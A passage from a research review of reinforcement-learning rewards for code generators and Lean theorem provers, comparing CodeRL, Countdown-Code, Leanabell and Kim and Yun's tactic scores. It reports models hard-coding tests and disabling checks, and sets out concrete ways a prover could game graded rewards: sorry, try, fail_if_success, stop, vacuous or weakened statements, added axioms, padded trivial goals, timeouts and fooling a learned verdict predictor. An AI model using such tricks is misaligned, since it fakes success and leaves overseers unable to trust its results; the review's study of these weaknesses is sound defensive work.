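With one such condition for each test, the function passes all three and is useless for any other input. Le and colleagues warn that visible tests might "very occasionally" encourage a model to hard-code answers in this way. They kept the format so their results would be comparable with earlier ones, and they don't report any instance of the behaviour.

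The warning also has little to do with CodeRL's reward. The reinforcement learning used only APPS, so the model never earned a reward for passing MBPP's visible tests. If it hard-coded any answers, it did so because the prompt included them.

On APPS, programs passed the example tests in the problem descriptions more often than the hidden tests. Either hard-coding or ordinary mistakes would produce such a gap. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to the example tests covering fewer cases.

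Khalifa and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by testing their trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether a solution copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. A program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones did not automatically count as gamed.

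Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be gamed rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised training and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after the supervised stage and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on LeetCodeDataset, a harder benchmark, where the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 14%.

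These are the clearest measurements of hard-coding among the cases here, but they depend on the judge. Its agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to trust the large rise from 4% to 41%, but not the exact percentages.

Measuring hard-coded answers as a share of passing solutions could also exaggerate the rise. If training made a model worse at solving problems honestly, that share would grow even if the number of hard-coded answers stayed the same. This effect may explain some of the increase from 4% to 41%, but probably not all of it, since that would require the number of honest solutions to fall by about 94%.

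In Countdown-Code, the models had learned to disable tests or change the puzzle. None had earned a reward for hard-coding on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues therefore argue that training strengthened a general tendency to exploit the reward, which then took a different form on the new tasks. If so, checking a model only for the trick it used in training can miss this tendency.

### Why the early papers' silence proves little

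The early teams had few ways of noticing gaming. They measured compile rates, similarity to reference programs, types of error and the share of problems solved. None of these measures distinguishes a serious but incorrect solution from a program that only avoids errors. Khalifa and colleagues could detect gaming because they had a second, reliable check that the policy couldn't influence. For CodeRL, the nearest equivalent would have been to read a random sample of the programs that ran but failed their tests.

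The models were also small. CodeRL and PPOCoder used versions of CodeT5 with at most 770 million parameters, whereas the smallest models in Countdown-Code have about three billion. A weaker model is less likely to find a way to manipulate a test. But size may not be the explanation, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found a loophole by itself and Llama3.1-8B didn't use one even after seeing examples. Size also doesn't explain the absence of stubs, because even a very weak model can write `print(0)`.

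Another obstacle to gaming in CodeRL was that its training programs came from a frozen model. Suppose one program in a thousand is a stub and the reward favours stubs. If the policy writes new programs after each update, stubs become more common and later updates reinforce them more often. If their share doubled every round, they would make up about half of the samples after nine rounds. In a fixed collection, their share stays at one in a thousand. Liu and colleagues criticise CodeRL's fixed samples for limiting exploration, and the same limit makes it harder for the policy to discover a way of gaming the reward. PPOCoder and RLTF generated new programs during training, so they didn't have this obstacle.

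All four systems also had a supervised loss, a KL penalty or both to hold the policy close to normal code. Le and colleagues' test of the reinforcement loss alone is therefore the most informative. CodeT5 got worse, while GPT-Neo improved slightly, from 1.12% to 1.18% of problems solved. They attribute the decline to vanishing gradients, which made the updates too small to teach the model much. They don't describe the programs either model wrote in this test, so gaming remains possible.

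Training on example solutions protects a policy from gaming only if the examples don't game the test themselves. The early teams used programs written by people, which presumably contained few such tricks. In Countdown-Code, the same kind of training introduced the gaming, because another model wrote the examples and the only filter was the test that model had learned to bypass.

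## Which of these behaviours carry over to a proof checker?

Lean compiles programs as well as checking proofs, so one short file can show how the two differ. It contains a faulty program and a theorem about it:

```lean
def add (a b : Nat) : Nat := a - b

theorem add_correct (a b : Nat) : add a b = a + b := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts the definition of `add` without an error because subtraction on natural numbers has the required type. Only the theorem specifies what the function should do, and because the theorem is false, no real proof can replace the `sorry`.

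A program such as `print(0)` can compile without doing its assigned task. Unit tests usually serve as the program's specification, but they check only a few inputs. A theorem's statement is its own specification and includes every case the theorem covers. If Lean checks a proof of the unaltered statement and finds no errors, no `sorry` and no added axioms (statements assumed without proof), the proof is correct and needs no further tests.

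How the proof reaches its goal also doesn't matter. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* gives the example that when two assumptions have the same type, a program has to use the right one, but a proof may use either. The kernel checks whatever the tactics build, so a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but not a wrong proof.

A model can still game the grades given to failed proofs, because Lean guarantees nothing about them. It can also exploit the software around the checker, which supplies the statement, reads Lean's messages and turns them into a reward. If that software works correctly, the reward for success is much harder to game than in code training.

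Lean's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out after 60 seconds. With ten minutes each, 797 got a verdict, and 58.1% of these were valid. The verdict can also depend on the version of Lean. When the team checked 23,092 proofs with two versions, 259 verdicts differed, nearly always because the newer version rejected a proof the older one had accepted. Such rejections withhold reward from correct proofs without rewarding wrong ones.

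### What Lean reports when a proof fails

Python stops at the first error, so a run produces at most one, while Lean recovers from many errors and can report several in one file. Lean processes a file one command at a time, and a theorem and its proof form a single command.

| Message | Cause | What Lean does next |
|---|---|---|
| parse error | the text doesn't fit Lean's grammar | skips to the next command |
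| failed tactic | a tactic can't be applied to the current goal | abandons the script, unless something handles the failure |
| unsolved goals | the script ends with goals left over | continues with the next command |
| warning about `sorry` | the proof contains a placeholder | accepts the theorem |

According to the documentation of Lean's parser, Lean responds to a parse error by skipping ahead to the next keyword that begins a command. By default, it also hides most other errors in the same theorem, since the parse error may have caused them. Adding a missing bracket can therefore increase the number of reported errors by revealing the hidden ones.

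The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* compares a failed tactic to an exception, which travels upwards until something handles it. Nothing handles it in a plain list of tactics, so Lean never runs the remaining lines. In a discussion started by Cha (2025), *when does a branch in the first combinator change the goal?*, Jovan Gerbscheid put `repeat sorry` after a tactic that fails. The `repeat sorry` would have closed any remaining goal, but Lean reported the failed tactic and never reached that line.

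Lean checks for open goals when the script ends, so it can report "unsolved goals" even when every tactic succeeds. In Cha's example, the only tactic succeeded but left a goal open, and the message pointed to the word `by`, where the proof begins.

Some structures let the script continue after a failure. The `case` tactic, for instance, works on one named goal. If the proof of that goal fails, Lean records the error, inserts a `sorry` to close the goal and moves on to the next line. The theorem still counts as failed because the error stays in the log, but Lean can report further errors in the same proof.

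The number of errors Lean reports depends on a proof's layout as well as its mistakes. If two steps are wrong, Lean reports both when they are in separate `case` blocks, but only the first when they are in a plain list. The Lean Language Reference recommends marking each subgoal with a bullet to make proofs easier to read and maintain. Lean recovers from errors in bulleted blocks as it does in `case` blocks, so a reward that counts errors would penalise the recommended style.

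The reported position of an error isn't fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues made most of the errors in their collection of broken Lean proofs by replacing a theorem that the proof used with a similar one. They note that the resulting error may appear much later in the proof than the replacement.

### One theorem, three ways

The theorem from the first section states that "p and q" is true if p and q are each true. Suppose a policy splits the goal correctly but confuses the two assumptions:

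```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact hq
  case right => exact hp
```

The first `exact` gives a proof of q where the goal is p, so it fails with a type mismatch. The `case` lets Lean continue to the last line, which fails the same way. Lean therefore reports two errors, although swapping `hq` and `hp` would complete the proof.

The second version has the same mistakes but puts `try` in front of both steps. `try` runs a tactic and succeeds even if that tactic fails.

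```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  try case left => exact hq
  try case right => exact hp
```

Inside `try`, Lean switches off the recovery that `case` normally provides. Each failure reaches the `try`, which discards it and leaves the goal as it was. At the end of the script both goals are still open, and Lean reports them together in a single error:

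```
unsolved goals
case left
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ p

case right
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q
```

The position of the `try` matters because `case left => try exact hq` would leave a goal open at the end of the `case` block, and the two blocks would again produce two errors.

The third version makes no attempt:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  sorry
```

This produces no errors, only the warning that the declaration uses `sorry`.

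Suppose a designer adapts CodeRL's scale to Lean, with −1.0 for a parse error, −0.6 for a failed tactic, −0.3 for unsolved goals and +1.0 for a file without errors:

| Version | Errors | Warnings | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| two wrong steps | 2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| the same steps with `try` | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| `sorry` | 0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| correct proof | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |

The reward ranks the three failures in the reverse of the correct order. The first version is at least as close to a proof as the second, and the third contains no mathematics. A reward that subtracts a point for every error would produce the same ranking. If the designer counts the warning as a failure, `sorry` loses its reward of +1.0, but the `try` version still scores higher than the first.

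### Which behaviours pay in Lean?

The next table gives a verdict on each behaviour from code training. The third column covers proofs that fail anyway, and the fourth covers the full reward.

| Behaviour | Nearest counterpart in Lean | Can it improve the grade of a failed proof? | Can it earn the reward for success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank output | empty proof, `sorry` | yes | only if the software overlooks warnings or a missing theorem |
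| deletion | removing the failing steps | yes | only if what remains is a real proof |
| caught exceptions | `try` around the failing steps | yes | no |
| hard-coded answers | none for a fixed statement; otherwise an altered or empty statement | no | yes, if the policy can write part of the statement |
| constant answers | one tactic for every goal, added trivial goals | yes, if closed goals earn credit | only if the tactic really proves the goal |
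| tampering with tests | new axioms, bypassed checks | not needed | yes, if the software allows it |

### Blank output and deleted steps

The exact counterpart of CompCoder's blank file is an empty Lean file, which contains no errors because it contains nothing to check. Milikic and colleagues' verifier therefore rejects any candidate that declares no theorem. If the software supplies the statement and the policy writes only the part after `by`, a blank answer leaves the whole goal open and produces one "unsolved goals" error. That answer scores −0.3 on the adapted scale, higher than the attempt with two wrong steps.

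`sorry` is the more attractive stub because it removes even that error. The Mathlib Manual notes that `sorry` lets an author keep a valid skeleton while parts of the proof are missing. A good skeleton can be most of the work of a proof, so a designer might want to give it partial credit. But any credit for a skeleton also goes to the shortest one, `sorry` alone, unless another part of the reward measures how much progress the skeleton makes.

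Axiom Math's *verify proof* accepts a list of helper theorems that may contain `sorry`. The tool still checks that their statements match the given ones, but it ignores errors in their proofs. If a policy could choose the list, it could move the hard part of a proof into a helper theorem and leave that theorem unproved.

Deleting failing lines is a less effective way to avoid errors in Lean than in Python. Removing a line that crashes can let a Python program run to the end, and only the tests will show whether the line was needed. In Lean, removing a necessary step leaves its goal open, and the check at the end of the script reports the open goal. Deleting both `case` lines from the example gives the same single error as wrapping them in `try`. If Lean accepts the proof after a deletion, the deleted step was unnecessary and the change was a real repair.

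Mathlib's `stop` tactic combines deletion with a stub. It discards the rest of the script and closes the open goals with repeated uses of `sorry`. A policy could write `stop` above the failing lines and leave them in the proof. Lean would report no errors, and a search for the word "sorry" would find nothing in the proof, but Lean would still warn that the declaration uses `sorry`.

### Caught exceptions

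Catching exceptions carries over most directly. `try` turns a failed tactic into an unsolved goal, which raises the reward by 0.3 on the adapted scale, the same gain as a Python exception handler gets on CodeRL's scale. If the tactic inside `try` succeeds, `try` has no effect.

Other tactics have a similar effect. `repeat` applies a tactic until it fails, even if that happens on the first try, and does not itself fail. `fail_if_success` succeeds only if the tactic inside it fails, so a policy could fill a proof with wrong steps wrapped in `fail_if_success`, and Lean would report none of them.

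This matters for rewards that grade single tactics. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) count a tactic as locally sound if Lean's error log doesn't mention it. In a failed proof, such a tactic gets −0.05, but every tactic from the first error onwards gets −0.1. If each line of the example counts as one tactic, the version with two wrong steps gets −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1. With `try`, Lean's only error message is at `by`, so the rule, taken literally, gives every line −0.05.

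The `try` lines are locally sound, since leaving a goal unchanged can't introduce a mistake, but the grade is the same whether a step makes progress or does nothing. The advantage of 0.05 per tactic is small compared with the reward for a complete proof, which Kim and Yun add separately. But when every proof in a group fails, that reward has no effect, and only the differences between tactics remain.

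A penalty for every `try` would be a mistake, because the tactic has honest uses. Suppose the policy had written its wrong steps without `case`:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  try exact hq
  try exact hp
```

The first `try` fails to prove p and leaves the goal in place, so the second also applies to p. This time the assumption fits, and only q remains open. This is real progress, which the proof wouldn't have made without `try`.

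### Why hard-coding doesn't work on a fixed statement

A Python function can pass three visible tests by checking for their inputs. The same idea in Lean would look like this:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  if h : a = 2 ∧ b = 3 then
    simp [h]
  else
    skip
```

Python runs only one branch of an `if`, so the other branch can contain anything if the tests never reach it. The Lean Language Reference explains that in a proof, `a` and `b` stay abstract and Lean executes both branches. The first branch proves the equation when `a` is 2 and `b` is 3. The second must prove it for all other values, but `skip` does nothing, so Lean reports an unsolved goal. Proving each case separately is still valid when a statement covers finitely many cases.

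The nearest equivalent of a hard-coded answer is a changed question. If the policy writes the whole file, it can replace p ∧ q with an easier claim, or add an assumption that is never true:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) (h : False) : p ∧ q := by
  exact h.elim
```

Logicians call a theorem vacuous if its assumptions can never all hold. Lean correctly accepts a proof of such a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025) argues in a discussion among Lean users that a checking tool should compare an untrusted proof with a separate reference statement. Milikic and colleagues compare the proved statement with the reference statement as Lean prints them. Their comparison is sometimes too strict and rejects a proof that has only renamed a variable.

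The comparison must cover definitions. If the policy can redefine a function used in a statement, it can change the statement's meaning without changing its text. Axiom Math's tool therefore checks that the definitions match as well.

A fixed statement can also leave part of the work to the policy. Suppose the problem is to find all natural numbers whose square is twice the number. The correct answer is 0 and 2, but the policy may define the answer itself:

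```lean
def answer : Set Nat := {n | n * n = 2 * n}

theorem find_all (n : Nat) : n * n = 2 * n ↔ n ∈ answer := by
  exact Iff.rfl
```

If a problem asks for a set and the specification accepts any description of it, a model can give an answer that only repeats the question and still prove the required theorem. Even a perfect checker can't detect this, because the proof is correct and the fault is in the specification. A similar problem arises when a theorem's assumptions contradict each other by mistake, because every proof that uses the contradiction is valid and earns the full reward.

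### Constant answers and easy goals

A program that prints YES for every input can pass half the tests of a programming problem, but a theorem has no tests to pass by chance. Even if the policy tries the same general-purpose tactic on every goal, each goal the tactic closes has a real proof, so using one tactic often isn't gaming the reward.

Partial credit changes this. Suppose a reward depends on the share of goals that a proof closes, in imitation of a pass-rate reward. Lean's `have` tactic lets the author of a proof state and prove an intermediate claim at any point. A policy could insert eight lines such as this one, each with a different name:

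```lean
  have h1 : True := trivial
```

A proof that closes eight of its ten goals gets 80% of the credit, even if the two left open are the ones that matter. Easy tests similarly inflated the pass rate in code training, but there the policy couldn't add its own tests, whereas here it could add any number of easy goals. Kim and Yun's reward doesn't have this particular weakness, because it gives even an error-free tactic a negative score if the proof fails.

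### Tampering with the checker

In Countdown-Code, models rewrote the test that graded them. A policy that writes a complete Lean file can do something similar without touching any other file:

```lean
axiom anything (p : Prop) : p

theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  exact anything _
```

The first line assumes that every statement is true. Lean reports no error or warning, so this trick is harder to notice than `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false axioms undermine proofs. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary proofs may use three standard axioms from Lean's documentation, so the software has to check for any others.

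The list of axioms is also more reliable than the text of the proof. In *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, Hanson (2026) posted a theorem whose entire proof was `rfl`, a standard way to prove that two expressions are equal. Lean still warned that the theorem used `sorry`, and its list of axioms included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind that placeholder.

Lean's flexibility creates more ways around a weak check. A file can define new syntax that applies to everything after it, and one debugging option switches off the kernel's check. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by running compiled code and trusting the result. A definition's compiled code can also differ from its logical meaning, which can let a false claim pass. The verifier of Milikic and colleagues blocks neither `native_decide` nor user-defined syntax, so its verdicts depend on those features being harmless. According to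 the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a separate tool, `lean4checker`, can recheck a finished file with the kernel. Developers have introduced soundness bugs into the kernel while adding built-in operations, but exploiting one is much harder than writing an axiom.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, and for attempts that may be meant to mislead. For practical purposes, proofs from a policy in training belong in the second group, even if they aren't meant to mislead.

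Milikic and colleagues observed something similar when they partly replaced Lean with language models trained to predict whether it would accept a proof. Lean was too slow for their training, so they used the prediction for the proofs it hadn't finished checking in time, about 57% of the total. Between training steps 25 and 250, the share of invalid proofs that their best predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%. In separate runs with weaker predictors, the share reached 74.1% and 99.6%.

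The paper describes the results for the weaker predictors as consistent with reward hacking, or gaming. Part of the rise could instead come from a better policy making mistakes that are harder to spot. But a predictor that accepts 99.6% of invalid proofs hardly distinguishes them from valid ones. The prover trained with the best predictor still solved almost as many test problems on the first attempt as one trained with Lean alone (62.2% against 62.4%). Lean checked the remaining 43% of the proofs, which may have limited the damage from the predictor's errors.

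## What have provers trained on graded checker feedback shown?

Kim and Yun point out that few researchers have used Lean's detailed feedback to train provers. In their own experiment, a reward based on the position of the first error brought a modest gain, only part of which came from the grades. Other teams trained provers with pass-or-fail rewards, and their results show how far a prover can get without grades.

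### Pass-or-fail rewards

The usual test for these provers is miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. Half of them form the test set, so one percentage point in a test score is about 2.4 problems.

In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two seven-billion-parameter provers, one based on DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5 and the other on Goedel-Prover. After supervised training, they used GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem and no KL penalty. A proof that Lean accepts gets a fixed reward. Every other output gets the same penalty, whether it contains a syntax error, leaves goals unsolved or runs out of time.

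Warnings don't reduce the reward as long as verification succeeds. Zhang and colleagues had in mind warnings about redundant steps, and their description of the reward doesn't mention `sorry`, which also produces only a warning. A separate check would have to reject proofs that use `sorry`.

Training used only theorems that the policy had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 earlier attempts, to limit the number of groups in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 2 in 32, all 32 new attempts fail only 13% of the time, so a binary reward usually provides a signal. But the policy therefore never practises on theorems it can't yet prove, where error grades are supposed to help most.

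| Prover | Attempts per problem | Supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| based on DeepSeek-Prover | 32 | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| based on DeepSeek-Prover | 128 | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| based on Goedel-Prover | 32 | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| based on Goedel-Prover | 128 | 59.4% | 61.1% |

Reinforcement learning added four to six problems in each row. The supervised stage did more for the DeepSeek-based prover, which had started at 48.2% with 32 attempts.

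That stage had also taught the provers to check their own proofs for mistakes, using examples written by a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues observed that this habit weakened during reinforcement learning. The reward depends only on the final verdict, so it reinforces checking only when checking changes that verdict.

### Error messages as text

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained provers to submit a proof to Lean in the middle of their reasoning, read the error message, and rewrite the proof. To prepare the provers, they used supervised training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's corrections of failed proofs.

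The reward stayed simple, with a large component for whether the proof compiled and a smaller one for whether the output followed the required format. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every proof succeeds or every proof fails. The policy's context included Lean's messages, but the update excluded those tokens because the policy hadn't generated them.

As a comparison, Ji and colleagues trained the same starting models with the same reward and algorithm but without showing them the messages. All results are for the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts:

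| Training | Based on Kimina-Prover | Based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| before this training | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| reinforcement learning without messages | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| with messages, first proof only | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| with messages, after one correction | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The provers trained with error messages were no better at writing a first proof than those trained without them. Their advantage came from correcting the proof after reading what had gone wrong. A correction is an extra attempt, so the comparison isn't quite even. But extra attempts alone don't explain the result, because the original Kimina-based model reached only 67.2% with 128 attempts.

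Ji and colleagues also tried to build a finer reward from the details of Lean's feedback. They report no favourable results and kept the simple reward, although they still think the idea deserves more work. Other designs may still work, but in their experiments the feedback helped only when the prover received it as text.

### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun give every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1, so even sound steps are penalised.

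They combine these scores with the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof, which applies to every token. For each tactic, they add

score of the tactic − group success rate

The addition applies only to the first token of the tactic, which is normally its name, such as `apply` or `have`. Kim and Yun argue that this token determines how the proof continues. In their experiments, applying the addition to all tokens or only to the last one gave worse results on miniF2F.

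Kim and Yun sampled four proofs per theorem. The next table shows the total advantage when one of the four succeeds and when none does, with the standard deviation calculated over all four samples.

| Token | One of four succeeds | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| first token of a tactic, successful proof | +2.48 | – |
| other tokens, successful proof | +1.73 | – |
| first token of a tactic before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
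| first token of a tactic from the first error on | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| other tokens, failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

When one proof in a group succeeds, the position of the error hardly matters, because the 0.05 difference is small compared with the other differences in reward. It matters when every proof fails, because the larger penalty is twice the smaller one. This is common with only four proofs per group. If the policy proves a theorem 20% of the time, all four attempts fail in 41% of groups.

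In those groups, no part of a failed proof gets a positive advantage that would make it more probable. CodeRL's scale would give the highest-ranked failures a positive advantage in a group where some failures rank above others. Kim and Yun's scores penalize every tactic, and penalize those after an error more. A sound tactic can still become more probable relative to an unsound alternative.

### Why tactics after an error count as errors

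Kim and Yun treat a proof as beyond repair after its first error, because the policy generates the proof from left to right and everything after the error builds on it.

The rule also prevents lines that Lean skips after a failed tactic from counting as sound merely because no error message refers to them. Dropping the rule lowered results on both benchmarks.

But the rule is too strict when a proof has independent parts. Suppose the policy gets only the first half of the earlier example wrong:

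```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact hq
  case right => exact hq
```

The last line is correct, and Lean checks it despite the error above. The rule still gives that line −0.1, the same as the faulty line. The scores therefore depend on the order a proof handles its goals in. If the correct half came first, it would get −0.05.

### How much of the gain comes from the grades?

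Kim and Yun trained two provers on 10,000 theorems and tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, whose test set contains 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks. For STP-Lean, the prover they examined in most detail, the results with 32 and 64 attempts were:

| Reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
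| success or failure only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| with tactic scores −0.05 and −0.1 | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| with tactic scores −0.05 and −0.5 | 57.0% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| −0.05 and −0.1, without the first-error rule | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| −0.05 and −0.1, without subtracting the success rate | 56.7% | 57.4% | 17.9% | 18.3% |

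The tactic scores beat the pass-or-fail reward in three of the four columns and tied in the fourth. The second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, beat its pass-or-fail version by 0.4 to 1.0 points in all four. The direction is consistent, but the differences are only one to three problems. Kim and Yun report standard deviations of up to about one point and don't describe repeated training runs, so chance could explain much of any single difference.

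The version that gives −0.1 to every tactic in a failed proof is the most useful comparison, because it scores a tactic only by whether the proof succeeded and ignores where the error occurred. It is a binary reward that puts extra weight on tactic names and still penalises them when the whole group fails. On miniF2F, it gained 2.0 and 0.8 points over the ordinary pass-or-fail reward, while the graded version gained 1.4 and 1.3. The averages are almost the same, so the grades don't seem necessary for the gain on miniF2F.

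Graded feedback looks better on ProofNet, where the graded version beat the ungraded one by 1.0 and 0.9 points, or about two of the 186 problems each time. Kim and Yun conclude that distinguishing sound from faulty tactics is essential. A two-problem difference is weak evidence for that, especially since increasing the penalty for faulty tactics from −0.1 to −0.5 brought no further benefit.

Training STP-Lean on the tactic scores without the separate advantage for the whole proof left it at 56.8% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, practically the same as before training. The tactic scores therefore weren't enough on their own to improve the prover, even though every tactic in a successful proof still got a score of 1.

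CodeRL did not compare its four reward levels with a binary reward, so it doesn't show what the four levels contributed. Kim and Yun made that comparison for provers, and their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from how the update distributes the checker's verdict across the tokens.

### Did the prover game its tactic scores?

Neither Kim and Yun nor the two Leanabell papers report gaming. Kim and Yun's evidence is incomplete because they didn't count wrapped tactics, useless steps or other tricks in failed proofs.

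In their measurements, the average proof length stayed stable, so the policy didn't drift towards very short or heavily padded proofs. The share of solved problems also rose slightly, and Lean checked every solution. Neither measurement gives much information about the proofs that still failed.

The reward curve couldn't have revealed gaming either. A policy can raise a failed tactic's score from −0.1 to at most −0.05 by avoiding visible errors. A tactic in a successful proof gets 1, so a slight increase in successes would hide that gain in the average reward.

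A stub is less advantageous here than on CodeRL's scale, because the form of GRPO that Kim and Yun used divides each proof's contribution by its length in tokens. Suppose that every proof in a group fails and that the verifier rejects `sorry`. The only tactic in a three-token stub then has a coefficient of −0.05 / 3, or about −0.017, while a faulty tactic in a 150-token proof has −0.1 / 150, or about −0.0007. The update therefore discourages the stub much more strongly each time it appears. Dividing by length also favours padding, because extra tokens shrink the penalty for each tactic, but the stable proof lengths suggest that the policy didn't exploit this.

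Timeouts leave a larger gap in the penalty. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and score both the proof and its tactics 0. A failed proof that finishes in time gets −0.05 or −0.1 per tactic, so a proof that times out scores higher. In a group without a successful proof, the timed-out proof avoids the penalty entirely. Their prompt also turns off Lean's own limit on computation, so a tactic that searches endlessly is likely to reach the 15-second limit instead of producing an error.

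A policy could exploit this by ending hopeless proofs with a slow tactic. Kim and Yun don't report how the share of timeouts changed during training, so it's unclear whether this happened. Giving a timeout the same score as the worst error would remove the incentive but would also penalise some correct proofs that are slow to check.

One of their examples shows what the scores miss even without gaming. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy

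f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

The trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the resulting equations, and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal was not a kind it can solve. The failed call got the larger penalty, and the nine substitutions got the smaller one because each was a legal step.

Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scheme doesn't identify such steps as unproductive. A policy that had learned to add legal but useless steps would write proofs like this one, but so might a prover that didn't know how to solve the problem, and one proof isn't enough to tell which it was. Useless steps also occur without tactic scores. In another of their examples, the original STP model ended a failed proof with nine repetitions of `assumption`, a tactic that looks for a matching hypothesis.

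### Who writes the statement?

The training problems in all of these experiments came with a theorem statement, which limits what the experiments can show about gaming. Kim and Yun's prompt contains the statement up to the word `by`, so the policy's task is to supply the proof. Ji and colleagues ask for complete Lean code, which gives the policy more room to change the statement. They count an attempt as successful only if it proves the given theorem, but they don't explain how they enforced this when they describe the reward.

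A policy that also writes the statement it has to prove could make verification easier by weakening the statement. In verification languages such as Dafny and Verus, a verifier checks a program against a specification of what it should do, and a model may write both. Its specification for a sorting function might require only that the output have the same length as the input. The verifier would then correctly accept a function that returns the list unchanged. Results from provers with fixed statements don't show how often training would lead to this.

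### When a model predicts Lean's verdict

The strongest sign of gaming comes from runs in which Milikic and colleagues partly replaced Lean with learned predictors, although these runs didn't use Lean's error messages as grades. Checking a batch of 1,024 proofs took about 420 seconds with 64 copies of Lean running in parallel, and 90 seconds with the best predictor.

This predictor consists of two language models. The first estimates whether a proof is valid. If it classifies the proof as valid, the second copies the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The predictor accepts the proof only if the second model predicts no error. On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the predictor matched Lean's verdict 87.8% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have matched it 59.2% of the time.

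The reward depends only on the verdict, apart from fixed deductions such as 0.02 for a timeout and 0.1 for malformed output. Failures therefore don't all receive the same reward, but the deductions don't depend on Lean's error messages and were the same in all the runs.

The predicted messages would be a poor basis for error grades because they were least reliable for invalid proofs, the only proofs for which error grades matter. Milikic and colleagues compared the predictions with Lean's actual output on a balanced sample. The match between the predicted and actual blocks of feedback was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 for valid proofs, but only 0.62 for invalid ones. The second model also accepted 260 of 1,002 invalid proofs.

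The next table gives the results on all 488 miniF2F problems after one pass through the training data. Where it lists Lean with a predictor, the predictor supplied only the verdicts that Lean hadn't returned in time.

| Source of the verdicts | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% |
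| Lean and the full predictor | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| full predictor without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and the first model alone | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and ModernBERT, a much smaller predictor | 48.4% | 63.1% |

Training with the full predictor was about 31% faster per step than training with Lean alone, and it worked nearly as well. A second run with a different random seed gave similar results. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds saved as much time but produced a weaker prover, so an imperfect prediction was more useful than treating every slow proof as a failure.

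After the run with ModernBERT, the prover solved about 26 fewer problems with one attempt per problem than it had at the start. ModernBERT already accepted 87.6% of invalid proofs at training step 25, and 99.3% by step 125. At that point, Lean had returned a verdict for only 28.5% of the proofs. If Lean checked valid and invalid proofs equally often, about 70% of the invalid ones counted as correct.

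Such a decline suggests that the update was reinforcing faulty proofs. A predictor that accepts nearly everything could fail to teach the policy anything, but that alone would not obviously cause the decline. The policy may have learned to exploit ModernBERT's errors, but Milikic and colleagues don't describe which features of the proofs caused those errors, so it is hard to distinguish gaming from ordinary deterioration under a bad reward.

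The full predictor's accuracy fell less, from 87.9% at step 25 to 81.9% at step 125, and then stayed almost constant. Lean's verdicts seem to have helped, because the same predictor without Lean produced a prover that scored 3.2 points lower at pass@1.

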